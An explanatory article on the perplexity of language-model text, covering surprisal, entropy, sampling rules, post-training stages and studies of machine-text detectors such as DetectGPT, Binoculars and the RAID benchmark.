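# Why language-model text has low perplexity, and how far instruction tuning explains it

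## What does it mean for a text to have low perplexity?

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a piece of text. Low perplexity means that the text was easy to predict. Researchers devised the measure to compare models on the same text, where the model with the lower perplexity is the better predictor. They can also use one model to compare several texts. Text that language models write usually has lower perplexity than text that people write.

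Two common explanations for the low perplexity of language-model text are the way any language model produces text and the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. To weigh them, we need to define a few terms and keep track of which model supplies the probabilities.

### Tokens, surprisal and perplexity

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the previous words. More precisely, it predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most English tokens are roughly whole words. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. In their simplified example with a four-word vocabulary, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 after "So long and thanks for", "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

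The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it:

$$s_i = -\log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with probability 1/4 has 2 bits, and one that was certain has 0. In the example, "all" has a surprisal of 1.18 bits and "that" has 3.64.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal per token. For a text of $n$ tokens,

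$$\mathrm{PPL} = 2^{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i} = p(w_1, \dots, w_n)^{-1/n}$$

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.125. The negative base-2 logarithms of these probabilities are 1, 2, 1 and 3 bits, which add up to 7 bits, or 1.75 bits per token. The perplexity is $2^{1.75}$, about 3.36. (Many papers use natural logarithms and raise $e$ rather than 2 to the average, which gives the same perplexity.) Averaging makes a long text comparable with a short one, since the probability of a whole text shrinks with every token.

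A perplexity of 3.36 means that, on average, the text was as hard to predict as a choice among 3.36 equally likely options. Jurafsky and Martin's chapter on *n gram language models* illustrates this with a language of three words, red, blue and green. Model A gives each word a probability of 1/3, while model B gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. The text "red red red red blue" has a perplexity of 3 under A and 1.89 under B. A text's perplexity therefore depends on the model used to measure it. In a more realistic example from the same chapter, 1.5 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* have a perplexity of 962 under a model that uses only how common each word is, 170 under one that also uses the previous word, and 109 under one that uses the previous two.

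Perplexities from two models are hard to compare if the models tokenize text differently, because the averages are then taken over different units. Low perplexity also does not mean that a text is well written. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) gives perplexities for a few machine-written continuations under the model OLMo2-13B. A passage made up of repetitions and one with very simple words and syntax had the lowest perplexities, while a short, grammatical sentence in which "carrot" modified "sound" had the highest.

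### Entropy, log loss and KL divergence

Perplexity describes a single text, so comparing sources of text requires averages over everything each source might produce. Below, $p$ is the distribution of human text and $q$ is the model's distribution.

$$H(q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[-\log q(y)]$$

$$L(p, q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[-\log q(y)]$$

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = L(p, q) - H(p)$$

$H(q)$ is the model's entropy, the average surprisal of text the model generates. $L(p,q)$ is its log loss, or cross-entropy, which is the average surprisal of human text under the model. Both appear below as averages per token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the extra surprisal from predicting human text with $q$ instead of the true distribution $p$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

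The three-word language illustrates what we can and cannot conclude from these quantities. Suppose A and B each produce a long text, choosing each word independently of the previous one, and we compute the perplexity of both texts under both models.

| | Perplexity under A | Perplexity under B |
|---|---|---|
| Text from A | 3 | 5 |
| Text from B | 3 | 1.89 |

Because KL divergence cannot be negative, no model predicts a source's text better than the source's own probabilities do. This inequality compares two models on the same text, within a row of the table: 3 is less than 5, and 1.89 is less than 3. The claim that machine text has low perplexity compares two texts under the same model, within a column, and the inequality does not determine which text scores lower. If B is the language model and A stands in for the human writer, the model's text has a much lower perplexity than the human's,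 1.89 against 5. If A is the language model, the two tie. If the human writer used only the word "red", human text would have a perplexity of 1.25 under B, lower than B's own output. Finding out whether real models resemble any of these cases requires measurement.

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) defines a model as entropy calibrated when $H(q) = L(p,q)$, that is, when its own text is on average exactly as predictable to it as human text. A calibrated model can still be wrong. For example, A is calibrated against text from B even though its probabilities are wrong for every word.

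### How probabilities become text

To generate text, a program picks a token according to some sampling rule, adds it to the context and runs the model again. The simplest rule draws each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. Jurafsky and Martin note that this produces weird sentences because, although each odd token is rare, there are so many of them that together they turn up fairly often. At the other extreme, greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, which tends to make text generic and repetitive.

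Most rules in use fall between these two. Temperature divides the model's raw scores by a number $\tau$ before they become probabilities. A $\tau$ below 1 makes likely tokens more likely, and a $\tau$ above 1 evens out the probabilities. Top-k sampling, as defined in the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* slides, draws only from the $k$ most likely tokens. Top-p, or nucleus, sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

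Each of these rules can lower perplexity without changing the model. The table below shows the average surprisal of the chosen word in the four-word example, always calculated from the model's original probabilities.

| Sampling rule | Average surprisal | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 1.75 bits | 3.37 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 1.48 bits | 2.78 |
| Top-k with k = 2 | 1.36 bits | 2.57 |
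| Greedy decoding | 1.18 bits | 2.27 |

Perplexity also depends on whether a researcher computes surprisal from the model's original probabilities or from those altered by the decoding rule. Under the altered probabilities, greedy text always has a perplexity of exactly 1, because greedy decoding gives the most likely token a probability of 1 at every step.

### From base model to assistant

Developers build an assistant in stages. They first pretrain a model to predict the next token in an enormous corpus, largely web pages. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and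 a definition of the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, the same base model after further training, gives the name and the dates of the two terms, then stops.

This further training is called post-training, and Lambert divides it into three methods. One of them, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), continues next-token prediction on example answers to instructions. The model is trained to predict only the answer's tokens, with the instruction as context.

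Preference tuning works on whole answers. People, or another model, judge which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to those judgements and then adjust the language model so that its answers earn more reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model on the pairs directly. The usual RLHF objective has a brake built in:

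$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the model being trained, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from. A larger $\beta$ keeps $\pi$ closer to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from a check that a program can run rather than from a judgement of quality. The standard case is a mathematics problem with a known answer, but the program can also check form, such as whether the answer contains a required keyword.

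The proportions of data used at each training stage have varied widely. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT recipe used roughly 10,000 instruction examples, then 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. In 2024, Tülu 3 used about a million examples for SFT, a million preference pairs, and only about 10,000 prompts for RLVR. By Lambert's account, there was no agreed recipe by 2026, and several developers were training specialist models and then distilling them into one, while others followed different sequences.

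The terms used for post-trained models often don't specify how the models were trained. "RLHF" became a popular name for post-training in general after ChatGPT made the technique famous. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) uses "aligned" for any model that has been through instruction tuning or RLHF, such as Llama-2-13B-Chat. Developers use "chat" and "instruct" in model names in much the same way. A paper that compares a base model with its "instruct" or "RLHF" version is therefore usually comparing the model before and after all of its post-training, and readers can't tell from the label which stage made the difference.

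### Low perplexity under which model?

The perplexity of machine text depends on the generator (the model that wrote the text), the sampling rule, and the scorer (the model whose probabilities are used in the calculation). "Machine text has low perplexity" can therefore mean different things for different combinations of the three.

Low perplexity can mean that a text is predictable to the model that generated it. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) uses the term "self-perplexity" for the set-up in which one model is both generator and scorer. In that set-up, text that was mostly the model's own often had the lowest perplexity, human text generally had higher perplexity, and human text that the model had revised fell in between. Each model has its own baseline, so these values are meaningful only in comparison with others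 from the same model. A generator also writes its answer with the prompt in its context, so if the scorer gets the answer without the prompt, even the same model will give many of the tokens a different probability.

Low perplexity can also mean that a text is predictable to a model other than the one that generated it. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports scores from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on 200 samples from M4, a collection of human and machine text. Machine text averaged a perplexity of 30.2 and human text 40.0, with standard deviations of 12.2 and 19.3, so the two groups overlap heavily. Since GPT-2 was not scoring its own output, a low score means that text typical of the generator is also likely under GPT-2's probabilities. Yet the machine text was harder to compress with an ordinary file-compression program, so its predictability did not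 come from repeating the same strings.

Low perplexity can also mean that the text scores lower than what people write on the same subject. Most readers have this comparison in mind. It needs matched material, because a recipe and a poem differ in perplexity whoever wrote them. *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (2023) is an early example that compares ChatGPT's answers with human ones. ChatGPT's answers had lower perplexity in both English and Chinese, for whole texts and for single sentences. Their scores clustered at low values, while the human answers had a long tail of high scores.

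### Two explanations and how to test them

One explanation for the low perplexity of language-model text is that it was sampled from a model. A model produces likely tokens more often than unlikely ones, so its text should be typical of its own distribution and fairly likely under other models trained on similar text. If this is the main cause, base-model text should already have lower perplexity than human writing, and post-training should lower it only a little further.

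The other explanation is that post-training, whether SFT, preference tuning or RLVR, makes the assistant's text predictable by concentrating probability on fewer tokens. If that is the main cause, plain samples from a base model should be about as hard to predict as human text, and the perplexity gap between model and human text should appear during post-training. Both causes could easily contribute, in which case the question is how much of the gap each explains.

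Comparing ChatGPT with human writers cannot separate these explanations, because ChatGPT is post-trained, its sampling rule may have excluded unlikely tokens, and a different model with its own biases scores the text. A cleaner test samples from a base model at temperature 1 without truncation, then compares the model's entropy with its log loss on human continuations of the same prompts. Entropy well below log loss would favour the first explanation. If entropy were equal to log loss or higher, the low perplexity of assistant text would have to have another source.

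Measuring entropy and log loss again on the post-trained version of that model shows what post-training changed. Entropy may fall, which makes the model's own text more predictable to it, or log loss may rise, which makes human text less predictable to it. Either change alone would widen the gap between them. Yang and colleagues similarly distinguish perplexity on a reference text, which measures how well a model fits that text, from the spread of the model's own output. They measure that spread with the branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per step. Cao and colleagues plot entropy calibration error against log loss for base and instruction-tuned versions of the same models. They also plot the base models at temperatures from 0.95 down to 0.8, which allows a direct comparison between post-training and changing only the sampling rule.

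Scoring human text, base-model text and post-trained text with the same model would separate changes in the writing from changes in the model that scores it. Repeating the tests on checkpoints saved after SFT, preference tuning and RLVR would show how much each stage contributes to any effect of post-training.

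## How much more predictable is machine text than human text?

Text from AI assistants usually has between a third and four fifths of the perplexity of human text on similar subjects, when scored by a model that wrote neither. The gap is smaller for base models, and one base model's text is harder to predict than human text. The measurements use different scorers and kinds of writing, so the ratios are safer to compare than the absolute values.

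### Measured gaps

*How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (2023) used the smallest version of GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of English answers from ChatGPT and from people. ChatGPT's answers had lower perplexity, but they also differed in style. Nearly nine in ten of the human answers came from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Volunteers who compared the two sets described ChatGPT's answers as formal and closely tied to the question, and the human answers as colloquial, with slang, irony and digressions. Slang and digressions probably raise perplexity regardless of who writes them.

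In *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) investigated why models often learn more from other models' answers than from human ones. They had GPT-4, Claude 3.5, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-13B-Chat answer questions on mathematics, programming and common sense that came with human reference solutions. They then used the Mistral and Llama models to score the answers and the human solutions. Under both scorers, the model-written answers had much lower perplexity than the human solutions, even those from GPT-4 and Claude. Here too, the texts differ in style. On the algebra problems, GPT-4's answers averaged 327 tokens and the reference solutions 162, and a solution that spells out every step is probably easier to predict token by token. Both scorers were also post-trained, so part of the gap could come from a change in how well they predict human text.

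*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (October 2026) found a smaller gap on M4, with machine text having about three quarters of the perplexity of human text under GPT-2. Most of the machine text came from Bloomz, an older instruction-tuned model. Despite its lower perplexity, the machine text was harder to compress. The paper suggests that models choose safe next words but draw on a wider vocabulary than people do. The wider vocabulary may be specific to Bloomz, because in the 2023 ChatGPT data the human writers had the larger vocabulary.

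AUC is a standard measure of how well a detector separates machine text from human text. It is the probability that a randomly chosen machine text gets a more machine-like score than a randomly chosen human one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the M4 dataset, a perplexity-based detector had an AUC of 0.76 for scientific abstracts, 0.61 for Reddit posts and 0.50 for Wikipedia articles, where it did no better than guessing.

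The broadest set of measurements comes from Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *RAID*, a benchmark for detectors of machine text. They collected about 15,000 human documents of eight kinds, including news, recipes, poems and film reviews. They gave each document's title to 11 generators and asked for a text of the same kind. The table gives the mean perplexity of the results under two base models, LLaMA 7B and GPT-2 XL.

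| Source of the text | Type | Under LLaMA 7B | Under GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 9.09 | 21.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | Base | 8.33 | 8.10 |
| Mistral 7B | Base | 7.74 | 17.9 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Post-trained | 4.31 | 10.3 |
| MPT 30B | Base | 14.0 | 66.9 |
| MPT 30B Chat | Post-trained | 7.06 | 56.3 |
| LLaMA 2 70B Chat | Post-trained | 3.33 | 9.76 |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci) | Post-trained | 3.90 | 8.12 |
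| ChatGPT | Post-trained | 3.39 | 9.31 |
| GPT-4 | Post-trained | 5.01 | 13.4 |
| Cohere command, completion interface | Post-trained | 5.67 | 23.7 |
| Cohere command, chat interface | Post-trained | 4.93 | 11.6 |

Under LLaMA 7B, every generator except the MPT base model produced text with a lower mean perplexity than the human documents. Under GPT-2 XL, both versions of MPT and one Cohere entry had a higher mean than the human documents. Dugan and colleagues report an average under GPT-2 XL of 23.8 for all machine text and 21.2 for human text, although they write that machine text has the lower mean perplexity under both scorers. The two MPT versions account for the higher machine average, which would be about 12 without them.

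The choice of scorer matters most for GPT-2's text. GPT-2 XL, which wrote the text, assigns it less than half the perplexity of human text, while LLaMA 7B assigns it a perplexity only 8% lower than that of human text.

Each figure in the table also combines texts generated under several sampling rules. Dugan and colleagues generated one text per prompt with greedy decoding and one with plain sampling. For the open models, they repeated both with a repetition penalty, which lowers the score of any token that has already appeared in the context. The penalty shifts the output towards less probable words, so it can raise perplexity considerably. A mean of perplexities also gives a lot of weight to a few very improbable texts. These two effects may explain MPT's 66.9, although Mistral's figure is below the human one under the same four settings.

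### How detectors use the gap

The simplest detector computes a text's perplexity and labels the text machine-written if that is below a threshold. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a favourable setting, where the model that generated the text also scored it. The text was sampled, without altering the probabilities, from five base models ranging from GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-NeoX with 20 billion. The AUC was 0.86 for GPT-2 and 0.77 for GPT-NeoX on news articles, 0.91 and 0.71 on Wikipedia passages, and 0.97 and 0.93 on short stories. So plain samples from these base models were usually more predictable to their own generator than human text was, but less reliably so for the larger models.

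DetectGPT, the method that Mitchell and colleagues proposed, compares a text with slightly altered versions of itself. It works as follows:

1. Mask random two-word spans until they cover 15% of the words.
2. Have another model, T5, fill the gaps with plausible words.
3. Repeat this many times (up to 100 in their experiments) and average the log probability of the altered versions $\tilde{x}$ under the scorer.
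4. Subtract that average from the log probability of the original text $x$:

$$d(x) = \log p(x) - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}[\log p(\tilde{x})]$$

The idea is that a model's samples tend to lie near local peaks of its probability function, so most small changes make them less likely. Small changes to human text may raise or lower its probability, which leaves $d(x)$ closer to zero. The altered versions keep the original's subject, so a difficult or obscure subject lowers both terms and its effect largely cancels out. On news articles by GPT-NeoX, DetectGPT had an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.77 for raw log probability. On the same model's stories, it made no difference. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) uses alternative tokens at each position instead of rewritten passages, which requires far less computation.

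Both versions can still fail when the scorer does not know the prompt. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which GPT-4 was asked for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The words "capybara" and "astrophysicist" are likely given that request, but a scorer that has only the answer gives them low probability. The log-perplexity of GPT-4's answer under the open model Falcon was 2.20, well above the average for both human and machine text, so a perplexity threshold would label it human.

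Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this by dividing the text's log-perplexity by a baseline that they call cross-perplexity. It uses two closely related models, Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version. If $p$ stands for the base model's next-token probabilities and $q$ for the instruction-tuned model's, both given the text so far, the score is

$$B = \frac{\sum_i -\log q(w_i)}{\sum_i \sum_v p(v)\,[-\log q(v)]}$$

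where $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary. The numerator adds up the surprisal of the tokens that occurred. The denominator adds up the surprisal one would expect if the base model had picked the next token at each point. A strange subject tends to raise both, because the two models become less certain together. The capybara text scored 0.73, comfortably below the threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly labelled it as machine text. Across several kinds of writing, it caught over 90% of ChatGPT's texts with a threshold that mislabelled one human text in 10,000.

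The formula also suggests that Binoculars should struggle to separate human writing from plain samples of Falcon-7B or a similar base model. When Falcon-7B generates a text by plain sampling, every token is a draw from $p$, so the expected numerator equals the denominator and the score should be close to 1. Human text also averages about 1. Hans and colleagues did detect completions by Falcon and LLaMA-2 models, so this need not hold for every way of sampling from a base model.

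### Texts that break the pattern

Short texts are harder to classify because their perplexity is averaged over fewer tokens. If the surprisal of individual tokens varies independently with a standard deviation of 3 bits, the average has a standard error of 0.15 bits over 400 tokens and 0.67 bits over 20 tokens. The gap in the M4 data is only about 0.4 bits per token, so one sentence is too short to show it, while a page is usually long enough.

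The 2023 ChatGPT study found that single sentences were also harder to classify with GLTR, a detector that counts how many tokens were among the scoring model's top 10, 100 or 1,000 predictions. When trained on English text of the same length as the test text, GLTR had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that penalizes both missed machine texts and false alarms) of 98 on whole answers and 88 on single sentences. When trained on whole answers, it scored 72 on single sentences.

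Some human text is as predictable as machine text. Famous documents appear many times in training data, so models partly memorise them. The US Constitution had a Binoculars score of 0.76, close to that of the capybara story, and Binoculars classified 3 of the 11 famous texts that Hans and colleagues tried as machine text. Random strings of tokens scored about 1.35, which Binoculars counts as strongly human. In languages that Falcon handles poorly, such as Urdu, Binoculars seldom mislabelled human text but missed much of the machine text.

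Using a diffusion language model can also remove the gap, at least on some tasks. Most language models write one token after another, but a diffusion model starts with a fully masked passage and fills in the blanks over several rounds, sometimes masking uncertain words again. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (Tarım and Onan, 2025) compared the diffusion model LLaDA with an ordinary LLaMA model on 500 scientific abstracts, using GPT-2 to measure perplexity.

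| Task | Human abstract | LLaMA | LLaDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the abstract | 43.0 | 18.4 | 44.6 |
| Write an abstract from the title | 43.0 | 25.3 | 17.3 |

When LLaDA rephrased human abstracts, its text was as hard to predict as the originals, but when given only a title, it produced the most predictable text of all. Tarım and Onan's conclusion that diffusion text closely resembles human text in perplexity therefore doesn't hold as a general rule. A likelier explanation for the first result is that LLaDA kept much of the original wording, since its rephrasings overlapped more with the source than LLaMA's did. Both models also ran at temperature 0, which itself lowers perplexity, so plain sampling might give a smaller gap between LLaMA's text and human text.

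The M4 data are the most puzzling exception. Raw GPT-2 perplexity was lower for the machine text, as expected, but Binoculars had an AUC of 0.217, far worse than chance. In 78% of pairs of one human and one machine text, it scored the human text as more machine-like. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* does not explain this result. The large share of Bloomz text may be responsible, since Hans and colleagues had good results on M4 texts by ChatGPT. Reading the score in the wrong direction would also produce this pattern.

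### Does the signal hold for base models?

If every language model's output were easy to recognise from its predictability, detectors should catch base models about as often as assistants. Dugan and colleagues tested 12 detectors, each set to wrongly flag 5% of the human documents. The table shows the percentage of machine texts that each of six detectors caught.

| Detector | GPT-2 base | Mistral base | Mistral chat | MPT base | MPT chat |
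|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 68.9 | 62.3 | 91.7 | 45.2 | 70.8 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 72.1 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 45.3 | 57.1 |
| GLTR | 66.6 | 49.1 | 75.4 | 35.4 | 52.5 |
| GPTZero (commercial) | 38.8 | 28.9 | 95.6 | 24.8 | 85.9 |
| Originality (commercial) | 99.1 | 71.0 | 95.5 | 58.1 | 76.2 |
| RoBERTa-large, trained on GPT-2 text | 96.3 | 47.6 | 60.5 | 52.6 | 41.6 |

The first three detectors use a language model's probabilities, and all of them caught the chat versions of Mistral and MPT more often than the base versions. For Binoculars, the difference was 29 percentage points with Mistral and 26 with MPT. These are the benchmark's only true pairs of base and post-trained models. Its "non-chat" group also includes a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions, and Binoculars caught 99.2% of that model's texts. This is consistent with post-training, rather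 than the chat format, making text easy to detect, although GPT-3 had no texts generated with a repetition penalty to bring its average down.

The sampling rule made at least as much difference. The published version of the benchmark groups the detectors into commercial products, openly available trained classifiers, and methods that use a language model's probabilities. Dugan and colleagues found detection rates of 90%, 84% and 89% for these groups on text generated with greedy decoding and no repetition penalty. With plain sampling and a repetition penalty, the rates were 44%, 34% and 20%. With only one of the two changes, they were between 51% and 70%. The comparison slightly overstates the effect of the penalty, because only the open generators, which include all the base models, were run with a penalty.

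The detectors did worst on base-model text produced by sampling with a penalty. On news articles, Binoculars caught all of GPT-4's greedy texts but only 0.1% of the Mistral base model's texts produced this way. Fast-DetectGPT caught 100% of the same GPT-4 texts and 0% of the equivalent MPT texts. Since the thresholds flag 5% of human documents, a rate near zero means that these texts looked less machine-like than human writing. Greedy decoding makes text look more machine-like, and it produced half of each base model's texts, so the base-model rates in the table would be even lower without those texts.

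Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* that two commercial detectors also classify unaltered base-model continuations mostly as human.

Results from trained classifiers are weaker evidence about perplexity than results from Binoculars or GLTR. A classifier learns whatever separates the human and machine texts in its training data, which may be style. GPTZero detected 95.6% of the texts from Mistral's chat version and 28.9% of those from its base version, a much wider gap than for any of the three probability-based methods, possibly because it had learned the style of chat assistants. The RoBERTa classifier in the table, trained on GPT-2's output, detected almost all of GPT-2's text and about half of Mistral's, so a detector can recognise base-model text if it has been trained on enough of it.

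The M4 study's RoBERTa classifier separated human from machine text perfectly in all five domains. One of these was Wikipedia, where perplexity did no better than guessing, so the classifier must have used something else. At its default threshold, however, it labelled 76.3% of human scientific abstracts as machine-written. The study concludes that the classifier was responding mainly to formality and varied vocabulary.

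Dugan and colleagues' perplexity measurements avoid this problem because they don't involve a classifier. Measured with LLaMA 7B, text from the Mistral base model had a perplexity 15% below that of human text, and text from the chat version was 53% below. With GPT-2 XL, the reductions were 16% and 51%. In bits per token, the drop from human text to Mistral's base text was a little over a fifth of the drop from human text to its chat text, with either scorer. With LLaMA 7B, MPT's base text had a perplexity 54% above the human figure, and its chat text was 22% below. In both families, chat text therefore had only about half the perplexity of base text when measured with LLaMA 7B.

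Even Mistral's figure of a fifth may come more from greedy decoding than from the base model's probabilities. On a measure of overlap between texts, Mistral's base texts scored 19.1, its chat texts 9.2, and human documents 7.6. The overlap was much lower with plain sampling than with greedy decoding. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* gave examples showing that repetition lowers perplexity.

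## Why would a model's own text be likely under that model?

The idea that machine text is predictable because it was sampled from a model rests on a theorem in information theory. The average surprisal of a long sample from a model, measured under that model, is close to the model's entropy. The theorem applies only to the model's own text, so it cannot by itself explain a gap in predictability between machine and human text.

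### Typical texts and likeliest texts

If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, heads has a surprisal of 0.15 bits and tails 3.32, so the entropy is 0.47 bits per toss. The most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, with an average surprisal of 0.15 bits. It is about 3.5 billion times as likely as any one sequence with exactly ten tails. But there are about 17 trillion such sequences, so ten tails turn up in 13% of runs, while 100 heads turn up in about one run in 38,000. Most runs have close to ten tails, so their average surprisal is close to 0.47 bits.

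The asymptotic equipartition property is the general form of this result. For $n$ independent draws from a distribution with entropy $H$, and any margin $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$P\left(\left|-\tfrac{1}{n}\log_2 p(w_1, \dots, w_n) - H\right| < \varepsilon\right) \to 1 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty$$

The sequences that fall within the margin form the typical set. For the coin, this set contains only about $2^{0.47n}$ of the $2^n$ possible sequences and excludes the most likely one, yet a long run almost certainly falls in it.

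A real model's most probable text can be very strange. *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?* (Meister, Vieira and Cotterell, 2020) cites a machine translation experiment in which an exact search for the most probable output returned an empty string more than half the time. The probability of a sensible translation is split among many possible wordings, while there is only one empty string. Plain sampling rarely produces the empty string, for the same reason that the coin rarely produces 100 heads.

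### The result for language models

The coin's version of the theorem does not apply to text, because tokens depend on each other. The classical extension to dependent symbols requires a source to be stationary (its rules do not change with position) and ergodic (one long enough sample reveals all its statistics). Most language models are neither, as Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) explain in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*. The next token can depend on a context of any length, and nothing can follow the end-of-text marker.

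A model might start by choosing, with equal probability, to write a recipe at 1 bit per token or a poem at 5 bits per token, and then never switch. Its average entropy would be 3 bits per token, but no long text by this model would have an average surprisal near 3.

Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2025), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, solved this by comparing each text with the entropy along that text. At every step the model has a full distribution over next tokens, and that distribution has an entropy. Averaging these entropies over a text $y$ gives

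$$h_n(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} H\big(q(\cdot \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\big)$$

Mudireddy and colleagues proved that the average surprisal of a long text sampled from $q$ approaches $h_n(y)$, without assuming that the model is stationary or ergodic. In the imaginary model, the average surprisal approaches 1 bit for recipes and 5 bits for poems.

Yang and colleagues give a short proof. Let $Z_t$ be the surprisal of token $t$ minus the entropy at that step. Entropy is the expected surprisal, so $Z_t$ has an average of zero whatever came before it. It follows that the values at two different steps are uncorrelated, because by the time the model draws the later token, the earlier value is a fixed number. The variance of a sum of uncorrelated terms is the sum of their variances. If no single variance exceeds $C$, Chebyshev's inequality then gives

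$$P\left(\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} Z_t\right| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le \frac{C}{n\varepsilon^2}$$

which shrinks to zero as the text grows. A limit $C$ exists because computers store probabilities with limited precision, so no token that the model can produce has an unboundedly large surprisal. If the standard deviation at each step is 3 bits, then $C$ is 9, and a 400-token text has at most a 9% chance of missing its entropy by half a bit or more.

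The proof also covers temperature and truncation, as long as surprisal and entropy are both calculated from the altered probabilities. Mudireddy and colleagues tested this on 512-token texts from GPT-2. When they sampled from the 100 most likely tokens, the entropy along the text averaged about 3.5 bits, equivalent to choosing among about 11 equally likely tokens. When they sampled from the top four, it averaged about 1.5 bits, or roughly three tokens. In both cases the surprisal stayed within two predicted standard deviations of the entropy. Yang and colleagues found the same agreement for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on several tasks, and the spread between samples shrank quickly within the first ten tokens.

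One of the GPT-2 texts repeated the same passage until it reached the length limit. Its surprisal and entropy fell together, as the theorem requires. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, found that GPT-2 gives a repeated phrase a higher probability each time it recurs, which would explain why such loops continue. The equipartition result holds whether or not a text loops, so it cannot explain why a model's entropy is high or low.

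Mudireddy and colleagues also scored two passages that GPT-2 had not written, a paragraph of their own and one by Claude 3 Opus. The average surprisal of both was several standard deviations away from GPT-2's entropy along the text. Two passages are a small sample, and the method exaggerates the difference. The researchers calculated the entropy from only the most likely tokens. When the actual next token was not among them, they replaced the least likely of these with it, which pushes the surprisal of any outside text above the entropy.

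### When does human text score higher?

The log loss of a model $q$ on human text from $p$ equals $H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$, so the gap between it and the model's own entropy is

$$L(p,q) - H(q) = \big[H(p) - H(q)\big] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

A positive gap means that the model predicts its own text better than it predicts human text. This happens when the model has lower entropy than human writing, or when it predicts human writing badly enough that the KL term outweighs any extra entropy of its own.

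Typicality guarantees only that a long sample from the model has a log loss of about $H(q)$, the model's entropy. If the model is entropy calibrated, human text also has a log loss of $H(q)$, so there is no gap between the two, even if the samples are typical. If a calibrated model's probabilities differ from those of human text, its entropy must exceed that of human text by exactly the KL divergence.

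Suppose people choose each word independently from four options with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. The table gives average surprisals under three models of this language. In the two rows with an altered sampling rule, the surprisals still come from the model's original probabilities.

| Model and sampling rule | Model's own text | Human text |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect model, plain sampling | 1.75 bits | 1.75 bits |
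| Perfect model, temperature 0.5 | 1.36 bits | 1.75 bits |
| Perfect model, greedy decoding | 1 bit | 1.75 bits |
| Flatter model (0.4, 0.3, 0.15, 0.15), plain sampling | 1.87 bits | 1.78 bits |
| Sharper model (0.7, 0.15, 0.075, 0.075), plain sampling | 1.33 bits | 1.88 bits |

With plain sampling, the perfect model's text is exactly as hard to predict as human text. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to about 0.73, 0.18, 0.05 and 0.05. The program then picks the first word, which has a surprisal of 1 bit, much more often, and the average falls to 1.36 bits. Greedy decoding picks that word every time, so the average is 1 bit. The whole gap from human text in these two rows comes from the sampling rule, because the model is the same.

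Human text is slightly more predictable under the flatter model than the model's own text, because the model picks the two rarest words 30% of the time, compared with 25% for people.

Text from the sharper model scores about the same as text from the perfect model at temperature 0.5, so the score of the machine text alone is not enough to tell whether the model or the sampling rule made it predictable. Scoring human text distinguishes the two cases, because it gets 1.88 bits under the sharper model and 1.75 under the perfect one. The sharper model scores human text about half a bit higher than its own text. Most of that gap comes from the model's low entropy, and the rest from its poorer fit to human writing.

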